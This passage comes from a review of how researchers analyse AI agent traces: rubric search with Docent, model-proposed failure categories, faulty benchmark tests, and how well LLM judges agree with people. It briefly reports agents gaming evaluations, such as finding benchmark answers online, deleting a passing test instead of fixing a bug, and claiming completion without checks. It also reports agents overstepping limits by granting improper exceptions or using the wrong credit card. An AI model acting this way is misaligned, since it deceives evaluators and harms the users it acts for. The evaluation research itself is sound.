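A full taxonomy isn't always necessary. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, lets researchers describe a behaviour in words and has language models search thousands of traces for it. The description and the procedure for deciding whether a trace matches it are together called a rubric. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used Docent on 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (finding information on the web), SciCode (programming scientific methods) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research).

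The six rubrics cover broken instructions, failed tool calls, obstacles in the environment, shortcuts, self-correction and verification. In over 60% of the failed runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction. On all three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed runs. Failed tool calls were a poor sign of failure, because almost every run on SciCode and CORE-Bench, successful or not, contained at least one.

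Two of the rubrics cover good behaviour, which most failure taxonomies leave out. Agents that repaired a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. The second result doesn't show that more checking would help, because stronger models may both check more and succeed more, and an agent can only check a result once it has got far enough to have one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for the failures they found. Correcting a failure might let the run succeed, or it might only expose the next error. To find out, they would have had to restore the run at that point, correct the error and let the agent continue.

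They checked a sample of the traces that Docent had flagged. This measures how often a flag is right but not how many cases Docent missed, so the true rates could be higher.

Searching for particular behaviour is especially useful for rare events that a general taxonomy would not list. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent on AssistantBench had located the benchmark's own answers online, and they also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. A handful of confirmed cases is enough to show that such a problem exists. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, the researcher can easily dismiss false alarms by hand and should worry mainly about missed cases. False alarms and missed cases both matter when estimating how common a behaviour is or whether it is associated with failure.

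### Categories proposed by a model

In all these pipelines people decide what the judge should look for, but a model can also propose the categories. Shi and colleagues started by giving each trace in a sample of failed runs to a separate instance of Claude Opus 4.7, which read the task, the test output and the trace and described the cause of the failure in one sentence, such as "deleted a previously-passing test rather than fixing the bug". They then grouped similar sentences and merged near-duplicates to get 16 draft labels.

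ATLAS derives between 15 and 30 codes from the traces without any hand-written labels. BrowserArena, which tests agents on real websites, uses clustering to group similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues cite pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors) as two recurring problems in BrowserArena.

This approach is quick and can find failures that nobody thought to list, but it tends to favour failures with a distinctive vocabulary. Descriptions of CAPTCHA failures nearly all contain the word "CAPTCHA", so they are easy to group. Unfounded assumptions about currency units and about time zones are similar mistakes, but their descriptions may share few words. If the model tends to attribute harness faults to the agent, the descriptions will repeat that error, and the groups will look more consistent as a result.

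People can judge the resulting list as they would one made by hand, by checking whether the codes cover the failures in new traces and whether two readers apply them alike. They can also check whether more runs succeed after a developer or another model uses the codes to change the agent. This second test is reasonable for someone who mainly wants a better agent, but it gives weaker evidence that the codes are accurate.

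Suppose a model gives the invented run the code "does not verify units", and the developer adds an instruction to verify units before calculating. The agent now prints the README a second time, in two parts, and finds line 31. The code was useful, although the real problem was arguably the shortened output. But the instruction "work more carefully" might have had the same effect. To show that the code itself made the difference, the developer would need to compare it with general advice of the same length, or with codes taken from unrelated traces. A correct code can also fail to improve the agent, as when the cause is a lack of knowledge that no prompt can supply.

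A case study by Cemri and colleagues illustrates the difficulty, although it used the hand-made MAST labels. They changed ChatDev so that its agents kept revising a program until the one acting as chief technology officer confirmed that all reviews were satisfied. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, and the judge found fewer failures across modes. Any change that improves an agent will probably lower most of its failure counts, so a drop across modes does not confirm that a particular label identified a cause.

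### When the test is at fault

All the counts so far rest on the assumption that the agent is at fault when a run fails. Shi and colleagues tested that assumption while assembling a new benchmark from the hardest tasks of existing ones. They started with 1,311 tasks that three leading models had solved in at most six of 18 attempts. An AI auditor compared each task's instructions with its test and with several traces, and it passed 307 tasks. Fourteen human reviewers then examined these and, across more than 30 benchmarks, rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

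The auditor had rejected far more than a third, but those rejections are weaker evidence because it also rejected tasks whose only difficulty was fussy formatting, and in a trial on 74 tasks it was stricter than a more capable model. The human figure should not be applied to whole benchmarks, because tasks with broken tests cannot be solved and so are concentrated among the hardest.

One fault was in MMAU, a benchmark for understanding audio. The software that connected it to the agents discarded the sound, so they had to judge a speaker's emotion from a transcript. In one software task, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests, and the other six required a data format missing from the instructions. In another, a test marked "30.4 percentage points" wrong and "0.304" right.

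Some answer keys were wrong. On several tasks, all 16 combinations of model and harness gave the same answer, which differed from the key, and the reviewers found that the agents were right. Such agreement is a good reason to check a task, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong, because models can share a misconception.

These faults also matter for the failure labels in the table above. Each combination of model and harness contributed almost 1,000 failed runs to that count. At three runs per task, the largest group must cover at least 332 tasks, more than the 307 that the auditor passed, so it almost certainly includes some broken tasks. Where the answer key is wrong, a correct answer meets the definition of "Wrong Factual Answer", because the judge only has to quote two values that differ. Shi and colleagues had drafted a label for tests that demand something the instructions never mention,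 but their annotators could not agree on when to use it, and it was among the first six labels dropped. Without a label for faulty tests, the judge had to attribute the failure to the agent or the environment, or leave the run unlabelled.

Kirgis and colleagues also used both models and people to find flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which made up half of the benchmark. They began with tasks that almost no agent solved, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones, and used them to write a rubric for two judge models. Then they checked every task by hand. Nine tasks had answer keys that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. A team at Amazon had earlier flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also found to be flawed.

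However, the search's rubric considered only failed runs, so it could not reveal tests that wrongly pass an agent. Correcting only the tests that wrongly fail agents will raise scores.

Kapoor and colleagues found an error of the other kind in the same benchmark. The official code for τ-Bench includes an agent that shows the model some worked examples before each task. Using Docent, they discovered that these examples came from the test itself. They discarded all of the agent's runs, which had cost about $1,000. They believe the leak would have gone unnoticed without automated analysis of the traces. Comparing the file of examples with the test would also have revealed it, but the researchers had relied on the official code, as most users of a benchmark do.

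### Is reading the traces necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues (May 2026) draw on cases like these to argue that no evaluation of agents is credible without analyzing the traces. People who rely on a benchmark score assume that it reflects what the agent can do, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will not cause damage while doing that work. A pass or fail result does not confirm any of these assumptions. An agent may pass because it copied a fix from the later history of the code it was meant to repair, or fail because the harness lacked a software package. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that reading traces is sufficient on its own.

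Better benchmarks, with clear instructions and sound tests, may well reduce the need for log analysis later on. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks grow longer and agents more inventive, so traces may still be needed to find problems. Building a better benchmark can also require log analysis. Shi and colleagues went through repeated rounds of reading traces and repairing tests to arrive at 82 sound tasks.

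Kirgis and colleagues argue against judging agents by results alone, because a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut that works in one test may not work outside it. They compare Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which have similar scores on τ-Bench Airline. In 13 tasks with customers who pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The opposing view, to which they are responding, is that reaching the goal by an unexpected route is also an ability, and that separate tests can look for dangerous behaviour.

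The comparison helps anyone choosing between the two models, but it does not fully answer the objection. An improper refund changes the airline's database, so a test with more pushy customers could have measured the same weakness from results alone. Their case is stronger for behaviour that does not affect the result, such as when a model considers giving wrong answers on purpose and then decides against it.

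The main objection to using judges for large-scale labelling is that they are also language models following complicated instructions, so they make mistakes and somebody has to evaluate them too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still label traces competently. Their own figures support this only in part. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 23 and 24 of the 25 flawed tasks, but they also flagged 12 and 9 tasks that the manual check had cleared. Judges this accurate can select tasks for a person to review, but their flags still need that review before they can be used to count flawed tasks.

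They also consider log analysis cheaper than alternatives such as running more tasks. Whether it is cheaper depends on the judge and the agent. Kapoor and colleagues' runs cost about $1.84 each on average, and Cemri and colleagues paid almost the same to label one trace. The comparison is rough because the traces and prices differ, but labelling every trace can apparently cost as much as running every task again. Reading a few traces closely costs far less and is enough to find some faults. For example, in the task whose simulated events never fired, the trace showed an empty list at every check for notifications.

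## How far judges and people agree on the reason for a failure

Researchers check whether machine labels are right by having people label some of the same traces and calculating κ, the agreement corrected for chance. Agreement is usually good on whether an agent succeeded, but much worse on why it failed.

### Judges against people

Cemri and colleagues tested their judge, o1, against their experts' labels on very few traces. It reached a κ of 0.77 with the experts, a recall of 77% (the share of the experts' failures that it found) and a precision of 83% (the share of its labels that the experts had also given). In the April 2025 version of the paper, they compared the judge's labels with those from the third round of human labelling, which covered five traces. The latest version describes the test set only as held-out traces from the agreement studies.

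The published scores don't quite fit the 70 yes/no decisions that such a round produces, but they do fit 84, which would be six traces:

| | Experts said yes | Experts said no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge said yes | 10 | 2 |
| Judge said no | 3 | 69 |

This table is a reconstruction from the smallest counts that reproduce the 94% accuracy and the other published scores. The judge scored lower without examples in its prompt, and those scores fit the same 84 decisions almost as well, with eight failures found, five missed and four false alarms. If these counts are right, the whole improvement from 0.58 to 0.77 came from two more failures found and two fewer false alarms.

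The sample contained only 13 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall runs from about 46% to 95%. At least one of the 14 modes can't have occurred in the sample, so nobody knows how well the judge recognises it. The κ of 0.79 on two new systems, which the paper's introduction mentions alongside the judge, measures agreement between people, not o1's performance.

On Shi and colleagues' much larger sample of 182 failed runs, the judge's pooled κ was 0.51, compared with 0.66 between the two human panels. On the six labels that the judge applied most reliably, its average κ was 0.61, compared with 0.71 for the panels. Shi and colleagues describe the judge as "essentially matching" people on these labels. That description is generous given the gap of 0.10, especially because they had tuned the definitions on the same runs.

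The two κ values also come from different comparisons. Shi and colleagues compared the panels with each other, but they compared the judge with a combined standard that counted a "yes" from either panel. Each panel would agree better with that standard than with the other panel, because the standard includes every "yes" that panel gave. In the earlier example of two raters and 100 traces, κ is 0.76 between the raters but 0.89 between each rater and the combined labels. The 0.66 is therefore not an upper limit for the judge's κ.

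The judge did worst where it had to establish that something was missing. "Unverified Claim" means an agent declared its task done without running an available check. The judge used this label about a tenth as often as people did. To apply it, the judge has to rule out eight more specific explanations and then confirm that no adequate check appears anywhere in the trace. "Syntax / Language Error" and "Silent Deliverable" are easier to identify, since one error message or one missing file can be enough. But clear evidence isn't always enough, since "Agent Timeout" was also below the threshold for reliability. "Wrong Target / Layer" was below the threshold too, but the human labels contained only two cases of it, which is too few to assess agreement.

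Other studies also show that judges agree with people less often on why an agent failed than on whether it failed. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) examines agents that answer questions from stored memories. Its judge agreed with people on 92% of 200 answers when marking them right or wrong (κ = 0.82), but on only 85% when sorting 200 wrong answers into three broad causes. Most of the disagreements were over whether the agent had failed to retrieve the right memory or failed to use it.

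*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a κ of 0.84 to 0.92 between the judge and the human annotator on whether an agent met each of its subgoals. That is probably a little high, because the researchers counted a case as agreement whenever the annotator marked it as ambiguous.

People can agree closely on causes if the definitions refer to things they can see. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 wrong verdicts by judges into seven root causes and agreed on 29 of them (κ = 0.957), which the paper attributes to definitions based on "concrete, observable behaviors". The sample is small, and the raters also saw the correct outcome and the judges' stated reasoning, which would have made the cause easier to identify.

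### Two judges on the same mistakes

Comparing one judge with another is much cheaper than paying people, and it can cover thousands of cases. Rahman and colleagues did this for the 6,967 mistakes they studied, with two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judges. Human annotators had already marked which steps were wrong, so the judges only had to classify the mistakes.

| What the judges decided | κ |
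|---|---|
| Whether the mistake fell early, midway or late in the run | 0.81 |
| Which of 10 families it belonged to | 0.66 |
| Whether it was a root or a downstream mistake | 0.64 |
| Which of 88 fine categories it belonged to | 0.30 |

The 0.81 should be higher. The judges knew the position of each mistake, and that position and the length of the run determine the answer, so two careful readers would agree every time. Some of the disagreement in the other rows may also come from carelessness rather than a real difference of opinion.

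Judges agree less often on the category of a mistake than on its family, partly because two judges who choose different families can't choose the same category. Given how common each family is, a κ of 0.66 means that the judges chose the same family for about three in four mistakes. Chance agreement among 88 categories is low, so a κ of 0.30 probably means that they chose the same category for about one in three. Even when they agreed on the family, they seem to have chosen different categories more than half the time.

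Neighbouring categories are also more likely to apply to the same step. Step 6 of the invented revenue run is both a "repeated action" and an "invalid command", which belong to the same family of faulty actions. A judge that may give only one fine label has to choose between them, and nothing in the trace makes either choice the right one. Rahman and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the families, the split between root and downstream mistakes, and the timing, and they report a range where the two judges' rates differ.

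People can agree reasonably well even when choosing from a long list of categories. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), two people labelled 150 failures from GitHub using 65 failure types and reached a κ of 0.65 on the type. Their agreement on the stage at which the failure occurred was only slightly higher (0.69), although there were far fewer stages to choose from. But agreement in an early pilot had been only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. The task was also easier than labelling whole traces, because the researchers had already split the reports into pieces containing one fault each.

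*BenchTrace* compares judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on six kinds of task:

| Task | Failure modes | Average steps | κ on failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 9 | 107 | 0.23 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 6 | 96 | 0.30 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 9 | 44 | 0.40 |
| Group Travel Planning | 4 | 7 | 0.43 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 15 | 83 | 0.53 |
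| Bundled Web Shopping | 7 | 6 | 0.64 |

The paper attributes the low κ values for Jericho and BabyAI to their more complex taxonomies, but ScienceWorld has the most failure modes and the second-highest κ. Run length fits slightly better, since the two tasks with the lowest κ have the longest runs, but ScienceWorld's runs are almost as long. The definitions of the modes may matter more, since those of loops and ignored warnings overlap in Jericho.

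These figures also overstate how much the judges agree. Both models started from the same draft annotation, produced by a set of fixed rules. The calculation included only failures that both models had called central to the outcome and had placed in largely the same steps. It therefore left out cases where they disagreed about what had gone wrong, and κ still fell to 0.23.

Judges, like people, can agree on a wrong label. The risk is greater for models from one company, which often share training data and methods and so may make the same mistakes. If two Gemini models both tend to blame the agent for faults in the harness, their agreement will raise κ even though the labels are wrong. Judges with unrelated weaknesses would disagree some of the time, and researchers could then check those labels. In *BenchTrace*, a human expert settled conflicts between Claude and Gemini over central failures,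 but an error that both models made would not have shown up as a conflict.

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) examines what happens to a model's written reasoning when developers store its weights less precisely to save memory. It does not cover agents. Two people sorted 300 answers into six categories and disagreed on 21 (κ = 0.906), each time about whether a correct answer showed enough working. Two passes by language-model judges over another 600 answers agreed on 71.3% of them. The two passes agreed on none of 36 cases of "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning, although the people had agreed on that category every time.

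Agreement between people therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge can apply the same definitions. This affects one of the study's main findings, that Confidence Snowballing falls from 15.8% of one small model's wrong answers to almost none under the strongest compression. Oladri and colleagues report less confidence in this category, but the finding depends on a label that the two judge passes did not assign consistently.

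### A failure type that depended on the prompt

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found the source of one such disagreement. The study is about mathematical reasoning rather than agents, but its procedure is familiar. A judge reads each transcript and looks for several kinds of failure, then a rule turns the judge's findings into one label.

Beesetty wanted to measure "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and later drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved word problems in eleven languages, giving 2,316 usable answers, of which 1,546 were wrong. The problems came from only eight basic designs with different numbers filled in. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as judge and quoted any evidence it found for Collapse, for "Reasoning Drift" (a sound start followed by an error that spreads) and for "Format Instability" (output that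 breaks the required structure). A fourth category covered everything else.

A simple program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one that had any evidence. Collapse was first in that order, and it was the most common failure in all twelve models.

50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty checked Drift before Collapse, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Using the same judge's findings each time, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% across the six orders that could change the result.

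Beesetty therefore withdrew the claim that Collapse dominates and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which doesn't depend on the order. Cemri and colleagues avoid the problem similarly, by judging each MAST mode separately. The problem can affect schemes that name one primary cause and, to some extent, Shi and colleagues' definitions. Their "Unverified Claim" label applies only after the judge has excluded a list of other labels, so its rate depends on that list as well as on how often agents skip a check.

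The overlap also varied by model, affecting 10.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures and 72.3% of failures by Neural-Chat-7b, the weakest model. A fixed order will therefore distort some models' failure distributions much more than others'.

Beesetty next asked native speakers of all eleven languages to review 179 of the transcripts. They and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.93), but barely better than chance on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse (κ = 0.09). Raw agreement on Collapse was also low, at 50.7% of the 142 wrong answers compared with 45.7% expected by chance, so the kappa paradox doesn't explain the low κ.

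A κ this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to use. To check, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language review the same 142 answers, then reran Claude Sonnet 5 with the instructions given to the human reviewers.

| Who labelled Collapse | κ |
|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 0.66 |
| First speakers and the judge with its original prompt | 0.07 |
| Second speakers and the judge with its original prompt | 0.09 |
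| Second speakers and the judge with the human instructions | 0.64 |
| The judge with its original prompt and with the human instructions | 0.20 |

The last two rows cover fewer answers because the judge could now reply "unclear". On the same answers, the new instructions raised κ with the second speakers from 0.15 under the original prompt to 0.64. With the new prompt, the model agreed much better with people than with its own earlier labels.

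The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original prompt also counted parts of the problem that the model had invented, told the judge to look for every failure type in every transcript, contained no example, and told the judge to work from the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four together, so it is unclear which mattered. The human agreement may be partly due to both groups of speakers seeing the same example, which could have led them to the same narrow reading of the definition.

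Adding a second model would not have exposed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original prompt, had a κ of about 0.33 with Claude Sonnet 5 but below 0.1 with either group of speakers. The two models come from different companies, so the shared prompt probably caused their common error. A researcher who compared only the models would have seen modest agreement and might have blamed the category.

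### Mistranslated problems

The judge also labelled 66.2% of the reviewed failures as Collapse, 1.81 times the 36.6% that the first native speakers labelled that way. Beesetty split the comparison by language and by group of problems, and found that much of the excess came from a single group of two problems.

One sentence in these problems gives each of a character's dogs "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer counts the character's 702 puppies as spotted, so 801 of the 900 puppies (89%) have spots. In the faulty translations, only 99 (11%) do. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages, even though many had correctly answered the translated question.

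The judge compared the models' reasoning with the reference answer and concluded that the models had noticed the puppies and then failed to count them properly. It found Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers, while the two groups of native speakers found it in 4 and 8. One of the second reviewers, who had not been asked about the translation, noted that the text never mentioned spots.

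Without that group of problems, the judge and the speakers reported Collapse at fairly similar rates (56.5% and 48.2%), with the judge finding it only 1.17 times as often. Agreement on individual answers hardly improved, however, with κ rising from 0.09 to 0.18. The judge and the speakers were often labelling different answers, which a comparison of totals would not show.

Beesetty almost missed the problem. The first six languages to come back from review were those in which the models did best, so the rates for the judge and people were nearly equal. A convenient sample of easy cases can therefore make a judge look unbiased. An automatic check also missed the faulty puppy problems because it compared the numbers in each translation, and none were missing.

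### Correcting a count for judge error

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its totals without correcting each label. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of traces without the failure that the judge leaves unflagged. The judge's flags are then a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

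observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation above.

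The reconstructed figures for MAST imply a sensitivity of 10/13, or 0.77, and a specificity of 69/71, or about 0.97. Suppose the judge flags a failure mode in 5% of traces. Then

true rate = (0.05 + 0.972 − 1) / (0.769 + 0.972 − 1) = 0.022 / 0.741, or about 3%.

A judge that raises a false alarm on 2.8% of clean traces would flag about 46 of MAST-Data's 1,642 traces for a failure mode that never occurred. If the judge flags a mode in only 2% of traces, correcting for false alarms gives a negative estimate, so the observed rate can't be distinguished from zero.

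| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% |

The judge overcounts rare failures, because its false alarms outnumber the cases it misses, and undercounts common ones, because it misses more cases than it wrongly flags. Uncorrected results therefore make a failure distribution look more even than it is.

MAST's published percentages can't be used directly in the formula, because they are shares of all failure labels and the formula needs the share of traces with each failure. If traces had three labels on average, information withholding, with 0.85% of the labels, would appear in about 2.6% of traces. False alarms alone could produce a higher rate than that.

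The corrected numbers are also much less certain than they look. The specificity estimate is based on two false alarms in 71 decisions, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.3% to almost 10%. Even if the sensitivity were exactly 0.77, an observed rate of 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 6%.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the judge errs equally often on every failure mode, which is almost certainly false. Shi and colleagues' judge came fairly close to people on some labels but, judging by how rarely it used "Unverified Claim", missed about nine in ten cases of it. Applying a single correction to every label would leave the estimate for "Unverified Claim" far too low and push others too high. Someone could estimate the error rates separately for each mode, but they would have to read many traces. Measuring a sensitivity of about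 0.77 to within ten percentage points requires about 68 real cases of a mode. If the mode occurs in 2% of traces, a random sample would need about 3,400 traces to contain that many, twice as many as MAST-Data has.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula more carefully, on a different subject. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with human labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers set any corrected rate to zero if the observed rate was below 3.2%, the judge's false-alarm rate, and included the uncertainty about both error rates in their confidence intervals. They had only one kind of judgement to correct, but still had to assume that the error rates stayed the same across all 65,704 pairs.

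The formula is least useful when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the denominator then comes close to zero, so small errors in the measured accuracy cause large swings in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a harder case, from agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch that contained failures, the judge flagged none, and no formula can recover the failure rate when the judge flags nothing.

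In other batches, a judge caught about one problem in five, which suggests that the true rate of problems was three to six times the reported rate. The paper treats this estimate as rough because the catch rate was based on kinds of problem, while the reported rate counted individual conversation turns.

### When the judge errs differently on two models

Comparing two models also requires assuming that the judge is equally accurate on both models' traces. Suppose an old and a new model both fail in a certain way in 10% of runs. The judge catches 90% of these failures in the old model's traces, where the errors are clumsy, but only 60% in the new model's, where the explanations are smoother. It also raises a false alarm on 3% of traces without the failure from either model. The judge will then report rates of 11.7% for the old model and 8.7% for the new one, so the failure will seem about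 a quarter less common in the new model.

Correcting both results with the judge's average sensitivity of 75% gives rates of 12.1% and 7.9%, which widens the gap between them even though the true rates are equal.

A judge may well treat models differently. Some labels depend on the agent's stated reasoning, which not every model reveals, so Rahman and colleagues treat their estimate of how often agents overlook their own mistakes as a lower bound. Judges may also favour their own output or that of related models, a bias that Beesetty says earlier research has documented. In Beesetty's study, Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the twelve models judged, and it was the only model whose most common failure stayed the same when the order of the categories changed. Its errors may have been easier to classify, or the judge may have read them more favourably, and the data are consistent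 with both explanations.

The same question arises for Shi and colleagues, whose judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also produced a third of the failed runs. Gemini had the lowest rate of "Algorithmic Bug" of the three models, both in its maker's harness and in the shared one. It may make fewer such errors, or, as the judge, it may be less likely to detect them in code like its own. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model would help show which explanation is right. The hand-labelled sample includes runs from all three models, but splitting its 182 runs three ways leaves few cases of any one label.

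A more direct solution is to label some traces by hand for every model in the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a method that starts from the failure rate people find in the hand-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. In the simplest form, the adjustment is the judge's rate on the full collection minus its rate on the sample. If people find a failure in 5% of a model's sampled traces, and the judge flags 7% of that sample but 9% of the full collection, the estimate is 5 + (9 − 7) = 7%. The full method gives the adjustment less weight when the judge's labels predict the human labels poorly. Each model's estimate uses human labels from its own traces, so the judge doesn't have to be equally accurate on every model, but people have to label a new sample for each model added to the comparison.

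## Finding the step where a run first went wrong

Most failed runs contain several mistakes, and a label for the whole run can describe any of them. In the invented revenue run, faulty actions are the most frequent type, but the agent would still have reported 4,812,300 euros if all its commands had been valid. Correcting the assumption about euros at step 3 would have made the run succeed and probably prevented the later mistakes, since the agent made them while puzzling over the high total.

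The same thing happens in real traces. The annotators for *AgentRx* recorded 22 failures in one run. In ten of them, a web-browsing agent failed to find an arrival time. In the other twelve, its supervisor tried to get the answer by email or phone, which the annotators considered a misreading of the user's request. The most frequent label therefore points to the supervisor's plan, although the annotators traced the run's failure to the first failed search.

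Many mistakes do no lasting harm. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed traces. They found 381, or 7.6 per trace, and treated one in each trace as critical, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, more than half of all the mistakes found. Another 104 persisted to the end, and the remaining 22 stayed uncorrected but had no effect, such as a miscounted list of search results that the agent never used.

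### Earlier datasets and their definitions

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each of 184 failed runs, annotators named the responsible agent and the "decisive error step", and explained their choice. The decisive error step is the earliest step at which replacing the action with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. The annotators had to judge this from reading alone, but re-running the agent from that step could test their judgment.

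*TRAIL*, published the same month, marks every error instead. Its four annotators found 841 errors in 148 traces and gave each one a location, a type and an impact rating, but did not identify which one first made the run go wrong. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of the total. Some of these occurred because the researchers added output length limits to the software agent's instructions to provoke errors.

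*AgentRx* goes back to labelling one step per run, the "first unrecoverable failure". Its 115 failed traces come from a simulated online shop (29), a system that investigates faults in cloud services (42) and the Who&When web tasks (44). Annotators first marked every failure in a run, then worked backwards from the end to find the earliest one the agent never recovered from. This took 20 to 24 minutes per trace.

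In one of the shop traces, a customer asks about T-shirts. At step 3 the agent starts to help without checking the customer's identity, which breaks the shop's policy. At step 7 it reports the wrong number of available T-shirts. The agent later checked the customer's identity before sharing anything personal, so the annotators chose the miscount as the root cause.

*AgentRx* also describes an automated method for finding such errors. A language model writes rules, called constraints, from the tool descriptions, the shop's policy and the run itself. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. The T-shirt constraint applies when the agent states how many options are available. A short program then finds the latest product data, counts the variants listed as available and compares the result with the agent's figure of 11. The numbers differ, so the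 program logs a violation with the evidence. Some constraints need a language model to check them, such as the rule that a customer must explicitly agree before the agent cancels an order. Finally, a judge reads the trace and the log, which it may overrule, and picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure.

The checks can raise false alarms. For example, if no number comes right before the word "available", the T-shirt program takes the first number in the agent's message, which could be a price.

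On the 29 shop traces, the log raised the judge's accuracy at finding the annotated step from 32% to as much as 54%, a gain of about six traces. On the 44 web traces, it lowered accuracy from 32% to 25%. The shop's written policy and structured product data are easy to turn into rules. The web tasks have no such policy, and their traces are over three times as long.

Because those 44 web traces came from Who&When, two teams had labelled the same runs, and they chose the same step in only 16. In one run where they disagreed, the Who&When team blamed a web-browsing agent that could not open some documents. The *AgentRx* team noted that the supervisor then handed the work to a file-reading agent, and blamed a later step where that agent tried to open a file path it had made up. Both labels can be right, although *AgentRx* presents its own as a correction. If the first agent had opened the documents,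 the run might well have succeeded, which is what Who&When's definition requires. A method that scores well on one of these datasets may therefore score badly on the other just because the labels differ.

### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

Rahman and colleagues judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, so their definition depends less on how the run ends. The definition's last condition is that a wrong step takes the run off any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, this would make recovery impossible. Since they go on to measure recovery, the condition must mean that the run can't succeed unless a later step makes up for the mistake.

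They applied this definition to 2,518 traces: 1,851 from tasks in a computer terminal, 565 from software repair and 102 from the analysis of biological data. The agents ran on models from six families, including Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and some runs reached 200 steps. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each trace. Their agreement (κ) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step came first. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few traces that remained unresolved. For at least the biology traces, the annotation screen also showed a language model's suggestions. The annotators were told to check these themselves, but seeing the same suggestions may have raised their agreement.

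The team used the labelled traces to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 traces that tests whether models can find the first mistake. They had written their 88 categories of mistake in advance, and 78 of them occurred in the software and terminal runs.

The table divides all 2,518 runs by result and by whether the annotators found a first mistake. Rahman and colleagues report the 343 and the 588, and the other two numbers follow from their totals.

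| | First mistake found | No mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 804 |
| Task failed | 783 | 588 |

Nobody could identify a wrong step in 588 of the failed runs (43%). Rahman and colleagues call these failures "diffuse" and think they build up through several weak decisions. Some of the runs may instead have failed because of a faulty test, or because the harness hid part of a file without notice. Those runs would also be in this group, because the definition doesn't count a step as wrong if the agent acted sensibly on what it knew. The findings about first mistakes don't apply to these 588 runs.

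Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, their written reasoning never acknowledged the first mistake. When agents did notice it, they were usually prompted by an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed it in only about one run in seven.

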